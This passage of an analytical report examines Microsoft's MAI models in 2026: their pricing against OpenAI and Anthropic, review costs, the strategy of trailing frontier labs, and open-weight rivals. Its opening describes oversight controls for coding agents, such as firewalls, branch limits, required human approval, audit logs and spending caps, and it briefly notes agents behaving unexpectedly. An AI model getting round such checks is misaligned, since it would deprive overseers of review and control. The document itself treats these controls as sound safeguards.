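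3. **Work.** The agent reads the code and edits it. A firewall restricts its internet access by default, although administrators can change the rules or turn the firewall off.
4. **Proposal.** The agent can save its work only to branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/". It can't write to the main version.
5. **Tests.** The repository's automated workflows wait until somebody with permission to change the code approves them. Such workflows can have access to passwords or publish software, so running them on unchecked code would be risky.
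6. **Review and merge.** The developer who made the request can't approve the result. If the repository requires an approval, a colleague has to read the change before anyone merges it into the main version.

On supported platforms, Agent 365 can show what somebody asked an agent to do, which models and tools it used and whether it succeeded. If invoices an agent handled turn out to be wrong a month later, this record makes it much easier to find out why.

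The last step, review, depends most on people, and cheap agents strain it the most. If agents propose 40 changes overnight and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers have ten hours of work waiting in the morning. A company that wants meaningful review may have to limit how many changes its agents propose, even if it could afford many more.

Spending needs limits too. Suppose a faulty script restarts a failed task every five minutes for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. At Microsoft's average costs, the 720 attempts would cost about $222 with Code 2 and $4,540 with Opus 5.5. Code 2 makes the accident less expensive, but a small overrun is also easier to miss and may continue for weeks. Agent 365's new spending forecasts, now in preview, could help a manager notice the overrun, but only a hard limit would stop it automatically.

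The 50 million registrations show that companies are using Agent 365, but not whether it prevents harm, because a company can register an agent and still give it far too much access. More useful evidence would be how many dangerous actions the controls blocked, how often employees approved exceptions, and which controls outside security testers got past.

### One supplier for the controls

In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026), Suleyman presents this kind of system as protection against dependence. He argues that any model could disappear because of a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift, so every model in a product should be replaceable. Foundry's router lets a company whose software calls it switch to another supplier's model without rewriting the software.

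But the company then depends on Microsoft for the router, and possibly for the agents' identities, sandboxes and logs. It might need only an afternoon of testing to replace a model, but replacing the system that holds every agent's permissions and history could take months. A fault in that system could also affect all the agents at once.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in which models the router chooses, because its own models are in the pool and it may earn more from them than from a competitor's. There is no evidence that the router favours them. Customers can look for bias by rerunning a sample of their requests on other models and comparing cost and quality.

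Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, has a broader concern about Microsoft IQ, which supplies agents with a company's documents, data and working knowledge. He wants companies to decide who controls that knowledge and who may act on it. The more an agent relies on context in Microsoft's format, the less a customer gains from being able to switch models.

Companies can reduce their dependence on a single supplier by using an open-source router, such as the one Branscombe (2026) describes in *As demand for model routing intensifies, Agent Router is the open-source alternative*. They would have to run and secure it themselves, which a small company may do worse than Microsoft. A reasonable compromise is to use Microsoft's tools but keep the routing rules, test cases and activity logs in a form that works elsewhere. The test cases matter most, because without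 them a company can't tell whether a replacement is any good.

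## How the prices compare with OpenAI and Anthropic

Before a company switches to Microsoft's models, it needs to know how much it would save. Microsoft made six price comparisons at Ignite, and they rest on different tests and different kinds of prices:

| Microsoft's model | Rival | Claimed quality | Claimed price | Test, effort and price basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of the rival's | About 40% | Four coding benchmarks, highest effort, Microsoft's price halved by a promotion |
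| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of the rival's | 5% | The same |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% | Three coding benchmarks, highest effort, Microsoft's price halved by a promotion |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% | The same |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Better | Less than 2% | CyberGym-E2E, unequal reasoning budgets, a price that Microsoft set for a model it doesn't sell by the token |
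| MAI Image 2.7 | GPT Image 2.6 | Higher rank | 20% | Votes on edited images, unknown quality setting for the rival |

For the coding models, "quality" means the average share of tasks solved. Code 2 failed tasks about 6% more often than Opus.

송 (2026), in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2*, reports that three of the four evaluations ran on Microsoft's own platform and in the Copilot command line without subagents. The fourth may have used a different set-up, which could affect both its cost and its score.

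The promotion matters more. Microsoft halved its own prices for the comparison and apparently left its rivals' at the normal rate. Anthropic's own rate card, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), spells out the distinction: "Promotional pricing is not a list price". The discount ends on 17 May 2027. Using the costs per task that Spcnet.it reports, and assuming that every token price then doubles, the ratios change like this:

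| Comparison | Cost per task, Microsoft and rival | Microsoft's cost as a share of the rival's, now | After 17 May 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.309 and $0.761 | 41% | 81% |
| Code 2 and Opus 5.5 | $0.309 and $6.306 | 5% | 10% |
| Code 2 Flash and GPT-6 Luna | $0.052 and $0.080 | 65% | 130% |
| Code 2 Flash and Haiku 5.5 | $0.052 and $0.319 | 16% | 33% |

Microsoft's advantage over Haiku is 16% by its own figures, not 20%. Flash currently costs less per task than OpenAI's Luna, but it will cost 30% more once the promotion ends, though it will still solve more of the tasks.

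### Eight times the price for 2% more

Microsoft says Code 2 costs 40% as much as Sol and 5% as much as Opus, which implies that Opus costs eight times as much as Sol. The ratio based on costs per task is 8.3. Opus solves 65.3% of tasks, about 2% more than Sol, which solves 64.1%.

By Microsoft's own numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol delivers 98% of Opus's quality for 12% of the price. Sol costs 45 cents more per task than Code 2 and scores 0.9 points higher, while Opus costs another $5.55 and scores another 1.2 points higher. The "5%" in Microsoft's headline is therefore largely due to Opus's high price on this test. Anyone choosing on price would first compare Code 2 with Sol, where the saving is far smaller.

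Is the eightfold gap believable? The list prices alone don't produce it. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, Opus costs exactly twice as much as Sol for every kind of token:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Storing text in the cache | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Output | $10.00 | $20.00 |

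The remaining factor of about four has to come from the number of tokens. If Opus had used only output tokens, $6.306 would have paid for 315,000 of them, against 76,000 for Sol. The real mix is surely different, but the comparison shows how many more tokens Opus used at the highest effort setting for a very similar score.

The same method splits Microsoft's savings into their parts:

| How many times cheaper Code 2 is | Against GPT-6.1 Sol | Against Claude Opus 5.5 |
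| --- | --- | --- |
| Because of its full list price | 2 | 4 |
| Because of the promotion | 2 | 2 |
| Because of the number of tokens it uses | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| All three multiplied | 2.5 | 20 |

A number below 1 in the third row means that Code 2 used more tokens than its rival. It used about 1.6 times as many as Sol, but only about 40% as many as Opus. These estimates are rough because they assume that Microsoft gives the same discount on cached text as its rivals. Cached text costs 5% of the input price with Sol and Opus, and 10% with MAI Code 1.1 Flash. If it also costs 10% with Code 2, then Code 2 used fewer tokens than the table suggests, and possibly no more than Sol.

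Outside measurements support a large cost gap between Opus and Sol. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) gives costs for a set of office tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, with the big models at maximum reasoning. Opus 5.5 cost $6.96 per task, 5.5 times as much as GPT-6 Sol, the version before 6.1, at $1.26. That gap is again far larger than the list prices would suggest. The work wasn't coding, and Paper Instruments sells a cheap model, so it gains if the large ones look expensive. Still, two companies with different tests both found that Opus uses several times as many tokens as Sol.

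Microsoft's figure for Opus doesn't look inflated either. When Artificial Analysis tested Copilot Fusion on three coding benchmarks, it measured a cost of $11.42 per task for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

Neither study establishes the cost at ordinary settings. In Snorkel AI's results, the cost of GPT-6 Astra nearly tripled between medium and extra-high effort for a gain of 1.5 points, which suggests that the highest setting is a poor guide to what a sensible customer would spend. If Opus behaves similarly, a team could run it at medium effort for about $2 a task. Code 2 would also be cheaper at medium effort, but nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published its cost per task at any setting.

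### From list price to the customer's bill

List prices are per token and evaluation costs are per benchmark task, but a company's monthly bill depends on how its developers use the models and on a few billing rules that neither figure includes.

Until the end of May 2026, most GitHub Copilot subscribers paid by the request, so a one-line question could cost the same as an hour of work by an agent. Since 1 June, GitHub has calculated their usage from the input, output and cached tokens they consume, at each model's listed rate (GitHub, 2026). It explained that Copilot had grown into a platform for long sessions of many steps, and that "agentic usage is becoming the default".

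GitHub converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each, and every plan includes some. The number of tasks they would cover at Microsoft's average costs varies enormously:

| Copilot plan | Monthly credits | Code 2 Flash | Code 2 | Code 2 after the promotion | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro, $10 | 1,500 | 288 | 48 | 24 | 19 | 2 |
| Pro+, $39 | 7,000 | 1,346 | 226 | 113 | 91 | 11 |
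| Max, $100 | 20,000 | 3,846 | 647 | 323 | 262 | 31 |

The allowances come from GitHub and include a flexible part on top of the base credits. Everyday requests are usually smaller than benchmark tasks at maximum effort, so most people would get more out of each plan than the table shows. Price still matters to an individual subscriber, because two difficult jobs with Opus could use up the $10 plan's allowance.

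The included credits also weaken the saving, because choosing Code 2 over Sol saves a developer nothing until the monthly allowance runs out. A developer who uses 800 of 1,500 credits in a month pays $10 whichever model did the work. In companies, GitHub pools the allowances, so one developer's light use can cover another's heavy use, and the company saves nothing by choosing Code 2 until the whole pool runs out.

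Completions, the short suggestions that appear as someone types, don't use credits on paid plans, so a team that uses Copilot mainly for completions will barely notice the new prices. Some subscribers on older annual plans still pay by the request. GitHub (2026) counted each of their requests to MAI Code 1.1 Flash as a quarter of a premium request, so using fewer tokens didn't lower their bill.

Long conversations can change how the models rank on cost. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, yet Haiku cost four times as much per task in Microsoft's test. A likely reason is that Haiku's prices rise fivefold once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, while Luna's rise only above 272,000, and by less. Agents working on a large repository easily pass 100,000 tokens. For a team that keeps its sessions short, Haiku could cost much less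 than the $0.319 per task in Microsoft's test, and possibly no more than Luna.

Caching has a similar effect. Suppose a developer's conversation has reached 200,000 tokens. While the cached copy exists, rereading it costs 2 cents with Sol and 4 cents with Opus. If the copy expires while the developer is at lunch, the provider must process and store everything again, which costs 50 cents with Sol and $1.00 with Opus. GitHub lists no storage charge for MAI Code 1.1 Flash. If Code 2 follows the same rules, rereading the cached copy would cost about 1 cent at the promotional price, and processing everything again would cost about 10 cents. Code 2 would then cost about half as much as Sol in an unbroken session and a fifth as much after a long break.

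Large customers also often negotiate discounts. The same percentage discount on every model leaves the price ratios unchanged but reduces the amount saved by choosing a cheaper model. A company with a discount from Anthropic but none from Microsoft has to compare its discounted Anthropic prices with Microsoft's list prices.

### Adding the cost of checking

None of these figures includes the time somebody spends on finding out whether the model did the job properly. Suppose a team lets a model attempt a task, checks the result and starts again if it is wrong. Each attempt costs *m* for the model and *r* for the review, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the team needs 1/*p* of them on average, so

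$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{m + r}{p}$$

Take a cheap model that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 76.8% of the time, and an expensive one that costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. The cheap one has 96% of the quality for 5% of the price, just as in Microsoft's claim about Opus. With free reviews, a solved task costs about 7 cents with the first model and $1.25 with the second. The two costs are equal when

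$$\frac{0.05 + r}{0.768} = \frac{1 + r}{0.80}, \quad \text{which gives } r = 22.75$$

The cheap model costs less overall unless each review costs more than $22.75, at which point the expensive model saves enough reviews to make up for its higher price. At $100 an hour, $22.75 covers a little under 14 minutes of a programmer's time.

Microsoft's real figures give the following results:

| Model | No review cost | $1.50 per review | $25 per review (15 minutes) |
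| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.49 | $2.86 | $40.05 |
| MAI Code 2, full price | $0.98 | $3.35 | $40.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.19 | $3.53 | $40.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.66 | $11.95 | $47.94 |

Adding the cost of 15 minutes of human checking reduces Code 2's saving against Sol from 60% to less than 1%, or 14 cents on a $40 job. The saving against Opus falls from 95% to 16%. At the promotional price, Code 2 is cheaper than Sol as long as a review costs less than about $31. At the full price, the limit is about $9, which pays for less than six minutes of a programmer's time.

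I wouldn't put much weight on the exact limits for Sol, since 0.9 points could be noise. But they show that the choice between Code 2 and Sol will hardly matter to a team that reviews everything by hand. If Code 2's changes took one minute longer to read, the extra time would cost $1.67, several times what the team saved on the model.

The choice between Code 2 and Opus also depends on the kind of work. On average, Code 2 is the better buy until a review costs about $180. With the SWE-Atlas pass rates and the same costs per task, that limit falls to about $18. That pays for 11 minutes of review, and reviewing a restructured codebase can easily take longer.

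After the promotion ends, Microsoft's Flash will cost 2.4 cents more per task than Luna, but it succeeds more often (61.0% against 55.1%). Flash will therefore be cheaper per solved task if a review costs more than 14 cents.

Having another model check the code also costs money. GitHub estimates that an automatic Copilot code review costs about 25 cents on average at the lowest effort level, $1.50 at the middle one and $10 at the highest, plus computing time on its servers. A middle-level review costs nearly five times as much as having Code 2 write the change.

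The formula gives a second attempt the same chance of success as the first, which favors weak models. In Shi and colleagues' security tests, however, failures tended to repeat. A team that keeps sending a hard task to the same cheap model may pay for repeated reviews without ever getting a solution.

### Other cheap models

Microsoft compared Code 2 with its rivals' stronger models but left out the one closest in price, OpenAI's middle model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra costs $1.00 for input and $5.00 for output, the same as Code 2 will cost after the promotion. 송, citing the site Fello AI, puts Flash's token price at about a tenth of Code 2's, so Flash's full price would be $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, the same as Luna's.

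Microsoft's full prices aren't unusually low. Its pitch is that customers get nearly the quality of Sol for the price of Terra. Microsoft hasn't published a test of Code 2 against Terra, which would show how good a deal that is.

Its coding comparison also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives no cost per task for Amazon's Ergo or for the Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the Chinese models have token prices similar to Code 2's. In June, The Decoder listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code at $0.95 for input and $4.00 for output, slightly below Code 2's full price and well above its promotional price. But the newer Kimi K3 costs more than GPT-6.1 Sol, at $3.00 for input and $15.00 for output in Copilot.

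The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as those with downloadable weights (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 9.05). The comparison groups models only by whether their weights are available, so part of the gap may be due to the open models being weaker. Code 2, a closed Microsoft model, currently costs a quarter as much per token as Sol, which is roughly what a customer would expect to pay for an open model.

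Small companies can also make a similar offer by building on open models. Paper Instruments trained its Ultramarine 1 Flash on top of the open GLM-5.3 Flash. On the company's own office tasks, the model scored within three points of Opus 5.5 for $0.13 per task, about 2% of Opus 5.5's cost, compared with 5% for Code 2. In both cases the seller designed the test, but the result suggests that a company no longer has to be Microsoft's size to offer near-frontier scores on a chosen kind of work at a small fraction of the price.

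### Price changes before and after the launch

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have cut prices in response to Microsoft yet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol the same day Microsoft launched its models, but it must have prepared that release beforehand.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already made their large price cuts. In September, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less, and credited better inference (running finished models) and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5, and 60% less for cached text.

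These cuts quickly erased Microsoft's earlier price advantage. In June, MAI Code 1 Flash at $0.75 and $4.50 undercut Haiku 4.5 at $1.00 and $5.00. At that price, it would now cost more than seven times as much as Haiku 5.5. The savings Microsoft measured in November may not last until the promotion ends in May, because its rivals will probably have changed their models and prices by then.

Promotions also make the prices harder to compare, and Microsoft isn't the only company to use them. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon in Copilot for $2.00 and $10.00 until 1 December, when the price was due to double.

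### Where the low prices may come from

Smaller models are the best-documented explanation for the prices, at least in the Flash line. Microsoft says MAI Code 1.1 Flash has only 5 billion active parameters, but the sizes of the November coding models are unknown. A model that only has to write code can be smaller because it can do without much of what a general assistant needs.

Model size can't explain how fast the prices fell, however. MAI Code 1 Flash version 1.1 has the same number of active parameters as the original and almost the same total, but its list price ten weeks later was 73% lower. GitHub attributed the cut to advances in "model and serving efficiency". Better serving efficiency, such as handling more requests at once on the same chip, can lower the cost of every token without changing the model's size. A lower profit margin would also reduce the price, and outsiders can't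 tell the two apart.

Microsoft also trains its models to use fewer tokens, which lowers the cost per task but not the price per token. Microsoft AI says MAI Code 1 Flash uses "adaptive solution length control", which keeps answers to simple requests short and leaves more room for hard ones. Code 2 clearly used fewer tokens than Opus at maximum effort, but it probably used more than Sol, so token use doesn't explain the saving over Sol.

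The fourth candidate is Maia 200, a chip Microsoft designed to run models. At Build in June, Suleyman said that MAI models ran on it with 1.4 times the performance per watt, on top of a 30% improvement that Nadella had announced. Aleinikov gives a figure of 1.7 times as many tokens per watt. Either would be an advance, but electricity is only part of the cost. If it made up a fifth of the total, producing 1.7 times as many tokens per watt would lower the cost of a token by about 8%.

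The chip could also save money by letting a data centre with a fixed power supply serve more customers. Microsoft wouldn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin either, although it would have to recover the cost of designing its own chip. But Maia 200 can hardly explain a price that is a quarter of Sol's. It is also unclear how much of the November models' work runs on Maia 200. The results published in June cover MAI Thinking 1 and the MAI models of that time.

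OpenAI's prices also give reason to doubt the chip's importance. GPT-6 Luna costs the same per token as Flash will at full price, and OpenAI doesn't use Maia 200 as a selling point. Any large developer with a small model and good serving software seems able to offer cheap tokens.

The promotion certainly lowers Microsoft's margins, because it halves revenue per token without changing costs. It also accounts for a factor of two in every coding price comparison. It is unknown whether Microsoft loses money at the promotional price, but the company has reasons to accept a thin margin for a while. Every task that moves from Opus or Sol to Code 2 keeps revenue inside Microsoft and produces usage data it needs to improve the next model.

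Once Code 2 arrives on OpenRouter, a low price there would be better evidence of low costs than a low price in Copilot, because Microsoft has no Copilot subscription to protect on OpenRouter and customers can switch to a rival in seconds.

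## Following the leading laboratories by about six months

A company can sell models more cheaply if it doesn't spend the money needed to be first. Microsoft's leaders have said since 2025 that its own models can trail the best ones by a few months, though the number of months they give keeps changing.

### What Suleyman and Nadella have said

Suleyman explained the strategy to CNBC in April 2025, in an interview that NBC San Diego carried. He said Microsoft would build models "three or six months behind" the leaders and try "to really play a very tight second". He called this approach "off-frontier", and said that waiting was cheaper and let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses. Microsoft also had little choice, because its contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI on its own.

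Microsoft's leaders sounded less content to stay second after the new contract of October 2025. Nadella told investors that month that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. In June 2026, Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier, and that it had the resources to catch up.

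By November, Microsoft was again aiming to stay slightly behind the leading laboratories. According to Monitor's *Microsoft*, Nadella told the New York Times DealBook summit that trailing by three to six months was acceptable if Microsoft could build its models with 5–20% of the computing power that the most capable models need. On 7 December, Suleyman said the gap was two months, "maybe three", and was deliberate because being first costs so much (Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

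Suleyman's estimate of the gap has fallen from between three and six months to two or three months, while Nadella still uses the older range. Their figures may not be comparable, since Nadella described a gap he could accept and Suleyman estimated the present one.

It is hard to test whether the gap is deliberate. Suleyman's superintelligence team has existed only since November 2025 and has spent most of that time closing the gap it started with. A company that couldn't go any faster could describe its position the same way. The evidence would be better if Microsoft caught up with the leaders and then decided that keeping up wasn't worth the money.

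### Self-sufficiency and superintelligence

Following the leading laboratories suits Microsoft's aim of self-sufficiency quite well. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped supplying Microsoft, a model three months behind theirs would keep most of Copilot running.

Following the leading laboratories by about six months is harder to reconcile with the company's talk of superintelligence. Suleyman's job now centres on a "superintelligence mission" and the core models, according to Technology Magazine's *Mustafa Suleyman*. At Build in June he defined "humanist superintelligence" as state-of-the-art AI designed to serve people and organisations without replacing them (Microsoft AI). He also promised to keep developers "at the absolute frontier", though Microsoft can do that by selling them other companies' models.

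Suleyman expects Microsoft to train models with 1,000 times as much computation as today's. MAI Base 2's main training run cost an estimated $60–75 million at outside rates. At the same price per operation, a run 1,000 times as large would cost $60–75 billion, or $6–7.5 billion if computing became ten times cheaper.

A three-month delay avoids little of that expense. Data centres take much longer than three months to build, so Microsoft would have to order the hardware long before it knew whether a rival's run of that size had worked, and would take much of the same financial risk as the leader.

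### Why it can pay to go second

A follower can save money more easily on research. If a laboratory tries ten ideas and nine fail, it pays for all ten, while a follower that learns which one worked pays only for that one. According to 财联社's *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人* (2026), Suleyman argues that while making models larger still works, it isn't worthwhile for Microsoft to spend heavily on the experiments needed to stay ahead. Some of his staff do such experiments, but this work isn't the main effort.

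How much a follower can learn depends on what the leaders reveal. Muon, the training method Microsoft adopted for Base 2, was public, and DeepSeek had also used it, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret. Microsoft also refuses to distil other companies' models, the usual shortcut for followers. But unlike most other followers, it has confidential technical information about OpenAI's models.

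Time alone also lowers the cost, because everybody's methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls to a sixth every year. A follower that waits *m* months then needs this share of the leader's computation:

$$6^{-m/12}$$

That comes to 64% after three months and 41% after six. At this pace, Microsoft would have to wait almost 11 months to reach the top of Nadella's 5–20% range and about 20 months to reach the bottom. Most of the saving he has in mind must therefore come from something other than waiting, such as skipped experiments, smaller specialised models or better methods developed at Microsoft. Suleyman says Base 2 took a quarter of the computation of OpenAI's comparable base model, which is just above Nadella's range.

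Nadella similarly argued in November 2025 that model makers may face a "winner's curse" (Patel, 2025, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's AGI Strategy*). The term comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value. A laboratory that pays for a breakthrough can end up in a similar position if rivals match the breakthrough before the laboratory has recovered its investment.

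Microsoft can also fit its models to products that people already use, and it trains them on records it collects of how people work with Copilot. Semafor reports that Microsoft cut off some employees' access to Anthropic's Claude Code and told them to use Copilot, partly to save money and partly to improve its own tool. Some of them resented the change. Microsoft says a tuned MAI model beat GPT-5.5 on quality for McKinsey's tasks at a tenth of the cost, but that result reflects tuning for one customer and doesn't show how the models compare in general.

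Nadella's essay *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, published in early December, extends the argument to customers. He writes that more capability now adds little to many well-defined business tasks, and that nobody needs a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to automate a routine workflow, according to 凤凰网科技's *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026). He says companies should first ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" (Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, finds the argument strong but convenient for the company that sells Copilot. It is convenient, but customers can easily test it by running their own routine tasks on a cheap model and an expensive one.

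### How far behind the models are

The lag runs from the day a leading model became available to the day Microsoft had one as good. Some of the rivals' dates are approximate, but they are good enough to test the six-month figure.

| Microsoft's claim | When the rival was available | Date of the claim | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI Thinking 1 is "right alongside" Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro | February 2026 | 2 June 2026 | About 4 months |
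| MAI Base 2, after some reinforcement learning, passes Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark | By the middle of 2026 | 17 November 2026 | About 4½ months or more |
| MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's average on four coding benchmarks | Between September and mid-November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | At most 2½ months |
| MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's average on the same tests | By October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | At least 2½ weeks |

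The limit for Sol comes from the date OpenAI released its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, in September. The lag for Opus 5.5 is only a minimum because it is measured from the model's first known outside test results, which Artificial Analysis published in October.

Suleyman's figure of two or three months fits the comparison with Sol, but not the two claims about general reasoning models. Customers faced even longer lags with those reasoning models. MAI Thinking 1 was in private preview in June, and Opus 4.6 was about six months old by the time Microsoft announced a public preview on 12 August. Base 2 was still in training when it passed Opus 4.8, so the lag for its customers was still growing.

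Microsoft also chose which rivals to measure against. Sol isn't OpenAI's strongest model, and the coding comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much per token. A model two months behind Sol could be considerably further behind Astra.

A match on a single benchmark can understate the lag because the follower usually picks the benchmark. If a model is four months behind on fixing bugs, seven on command-line work and ten on long research tasks, its maker can truthfully announce a four-month gap. MAI Thinking 1, for example, matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro but scored 13 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its lag on command-line work was therefore longer than four months. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) also pointed out that the SWE-Bench Pro result still needed a neutral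 check.

Easy tests cause a similar problem. Once the best models solve 97% of the questions, a follower's model can score within a point or two of a much better one, because the test has too few hard questions to separate them.

Release dates don't capture the whole lag, because laboratories test their models before selling them. In November, Suleyman said Base 2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal). GPT-5.6 was on the market by late July, so OpenAI must have finished that base model earlier. Base 2 finished pre-training around the end of September, more than two months after OpenAI's base model and perhaps much more.

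### If progress speeds up

A constant lag in months doesn't mean a constant gap in ability. If some measure of ability doubles every *T* months, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, then a model that is *L* months behind trails the leader by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every six months, a laboratory with a six-month lead can finish tasks twice as long as its follower can. If the length starts to double every three months, the same lead makes those tasks four times as long. Microsoft would then have to cut its lag to three months to keep the ratio at two.

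METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI that helps with research. If that pace is typical of the leading laboratories, the gap in ability may not have narrowed, even though Suleyman's figure for the lag fell from 3–6 months to 2–3 months.

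Another disadvantage of following is that a laboratory with the best model can use it to develop the next one, often before anybody else can buy it. Microsoft can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models for its research, but those companies may have stronger unreleased models.

The best reply is that many jobs don't get harder as models improve. If Microsoft's model can sort invoices well enough, a customer who needs that done doesn't care how far ahead the leader is. The gap matters for work that has only just become possible to automate, and faster progress creates more of that work. Suleyman himself expects models to exceed human performance on many digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest. A few months' delay would then affect many more jobs than it does now.

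The leaders might also slow down. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reported in September that several leading laboratories had announced a slower pace after agents behaved in unexpected ways. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity might help them coordinate a slowdown. If the leaders stopped at an agreed level, Microsoft could catch up without speeding up, although the limit would soon apply to Microsoft too.

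### Models that anyone can download

Other companies are also a few months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to estimate how far models with downloadable weights trail the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, the gap was about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

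By Suleyman's estimate, Microsoft is level with Kimi or slightly ahead. Even that may overstate Microsoft's position, because the estimate comes from its own chief of AI, whereas Raschka used an outside firm's scores.

This is awkward because a customer can run an open-weight model on any company's hardware and adapt it freely. Nadella has compared today's closed models to Windows and SQL Server, and open ones to Linux and MySQL. He welcomes the check that open models place on closed ones, but MAI Code 2 is also closed, so if open models hold down OpenAI's prices, they hold down Microsoft's too.

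Microsoft's own projects support the objection, because they produced specialised models that Microsoft did not pre-train. It helped build a system for Unilever to process trade claims, and Nadella says a tuned open-weight model matched a frontier model's results at far lower cost. Microsoft also built both versions of its decision model on open-weight models from other companies.

The case for Microsoft's own models is stronger in narrower fields. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models are further behind in security than Kimi is overall, while MAI Cyber 2 Flash tied with GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark. A customer that wants an American model with downloadable weights also has to accept Ergo's longer lag. One attraction of open models is that customers can tune the weights themselves, and Suleyman said in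 June that they would be able to do so with MAI models through outside hosting companies.

Customers who already use Copilot may choose Code 2 because it is convenient. They can select it from a menu, whereas an open-weight model may need a separate supplier, a security review and somebody to maintain it. But that convenience comes from Copilot, and Microsoft would have the same advantage if it offered a tuned open model there instead.

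### Hard tasks still go to OpenAI and Anthropic

Cheap models can handle most tasks and earn less than a third of the revenue. If a cheap model costs customers 5% as much as an expensive one and handles 90% of equally large tasks, the expensive model brings in 69% of the revenue. The expensive model's share of the profit would be even larger if its owner also charged a higher margin.

Microsoft compensates for this lag by also selling the leading laboratories' expensive models. Suleyman argues that Microsoft does not need to be at the frontier because its customers can already get frontier models through Microsoft. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Chief Says Future Models May Reach 1,000 Times Current Compute* (2026) gives the same account of his plans. Nadella adds that the partnership with OpenAI lets Microsoft earn money from OpenAI's models in the meantime. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI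 and has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits when either does well.

The arrangement matches how Nadella describes the company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said Microsoft has a chance to be a "trusted purveyor of a platform" on which others create value. A platform can do well without owning the best models, as long as their owners keep supplying them.

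Copilot relied on OpenAI until 2025. That summer, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, and Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who now runs both Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he recalled (Parekh, 2026, *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*). Copilot now sends tasks to a mix of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft models.

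In September, Nadella advised companies to use every model without depending on any one of them. His test is to replace the model and see whether the system's results collapse. Microsoft would pass that test for pictures and transcription, where its own models are near the top of outside rankings. It would probably do worse on hard coding and security work. MDASH still uses an OpenAI model for its hardest problems. Copilot Fusion, which Nadella's essay presents as proof that a system can deliver frontier results at lower cost, also still needs frontier models.

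Microsoft can comfortably trail the leading laboratories as long as it can also sell their models. Its rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032. If it lost access to them earlier, or if OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded large customers to buy directly, what Microsoft can offer would be a few months behind.

### What Microsoft says it has saved

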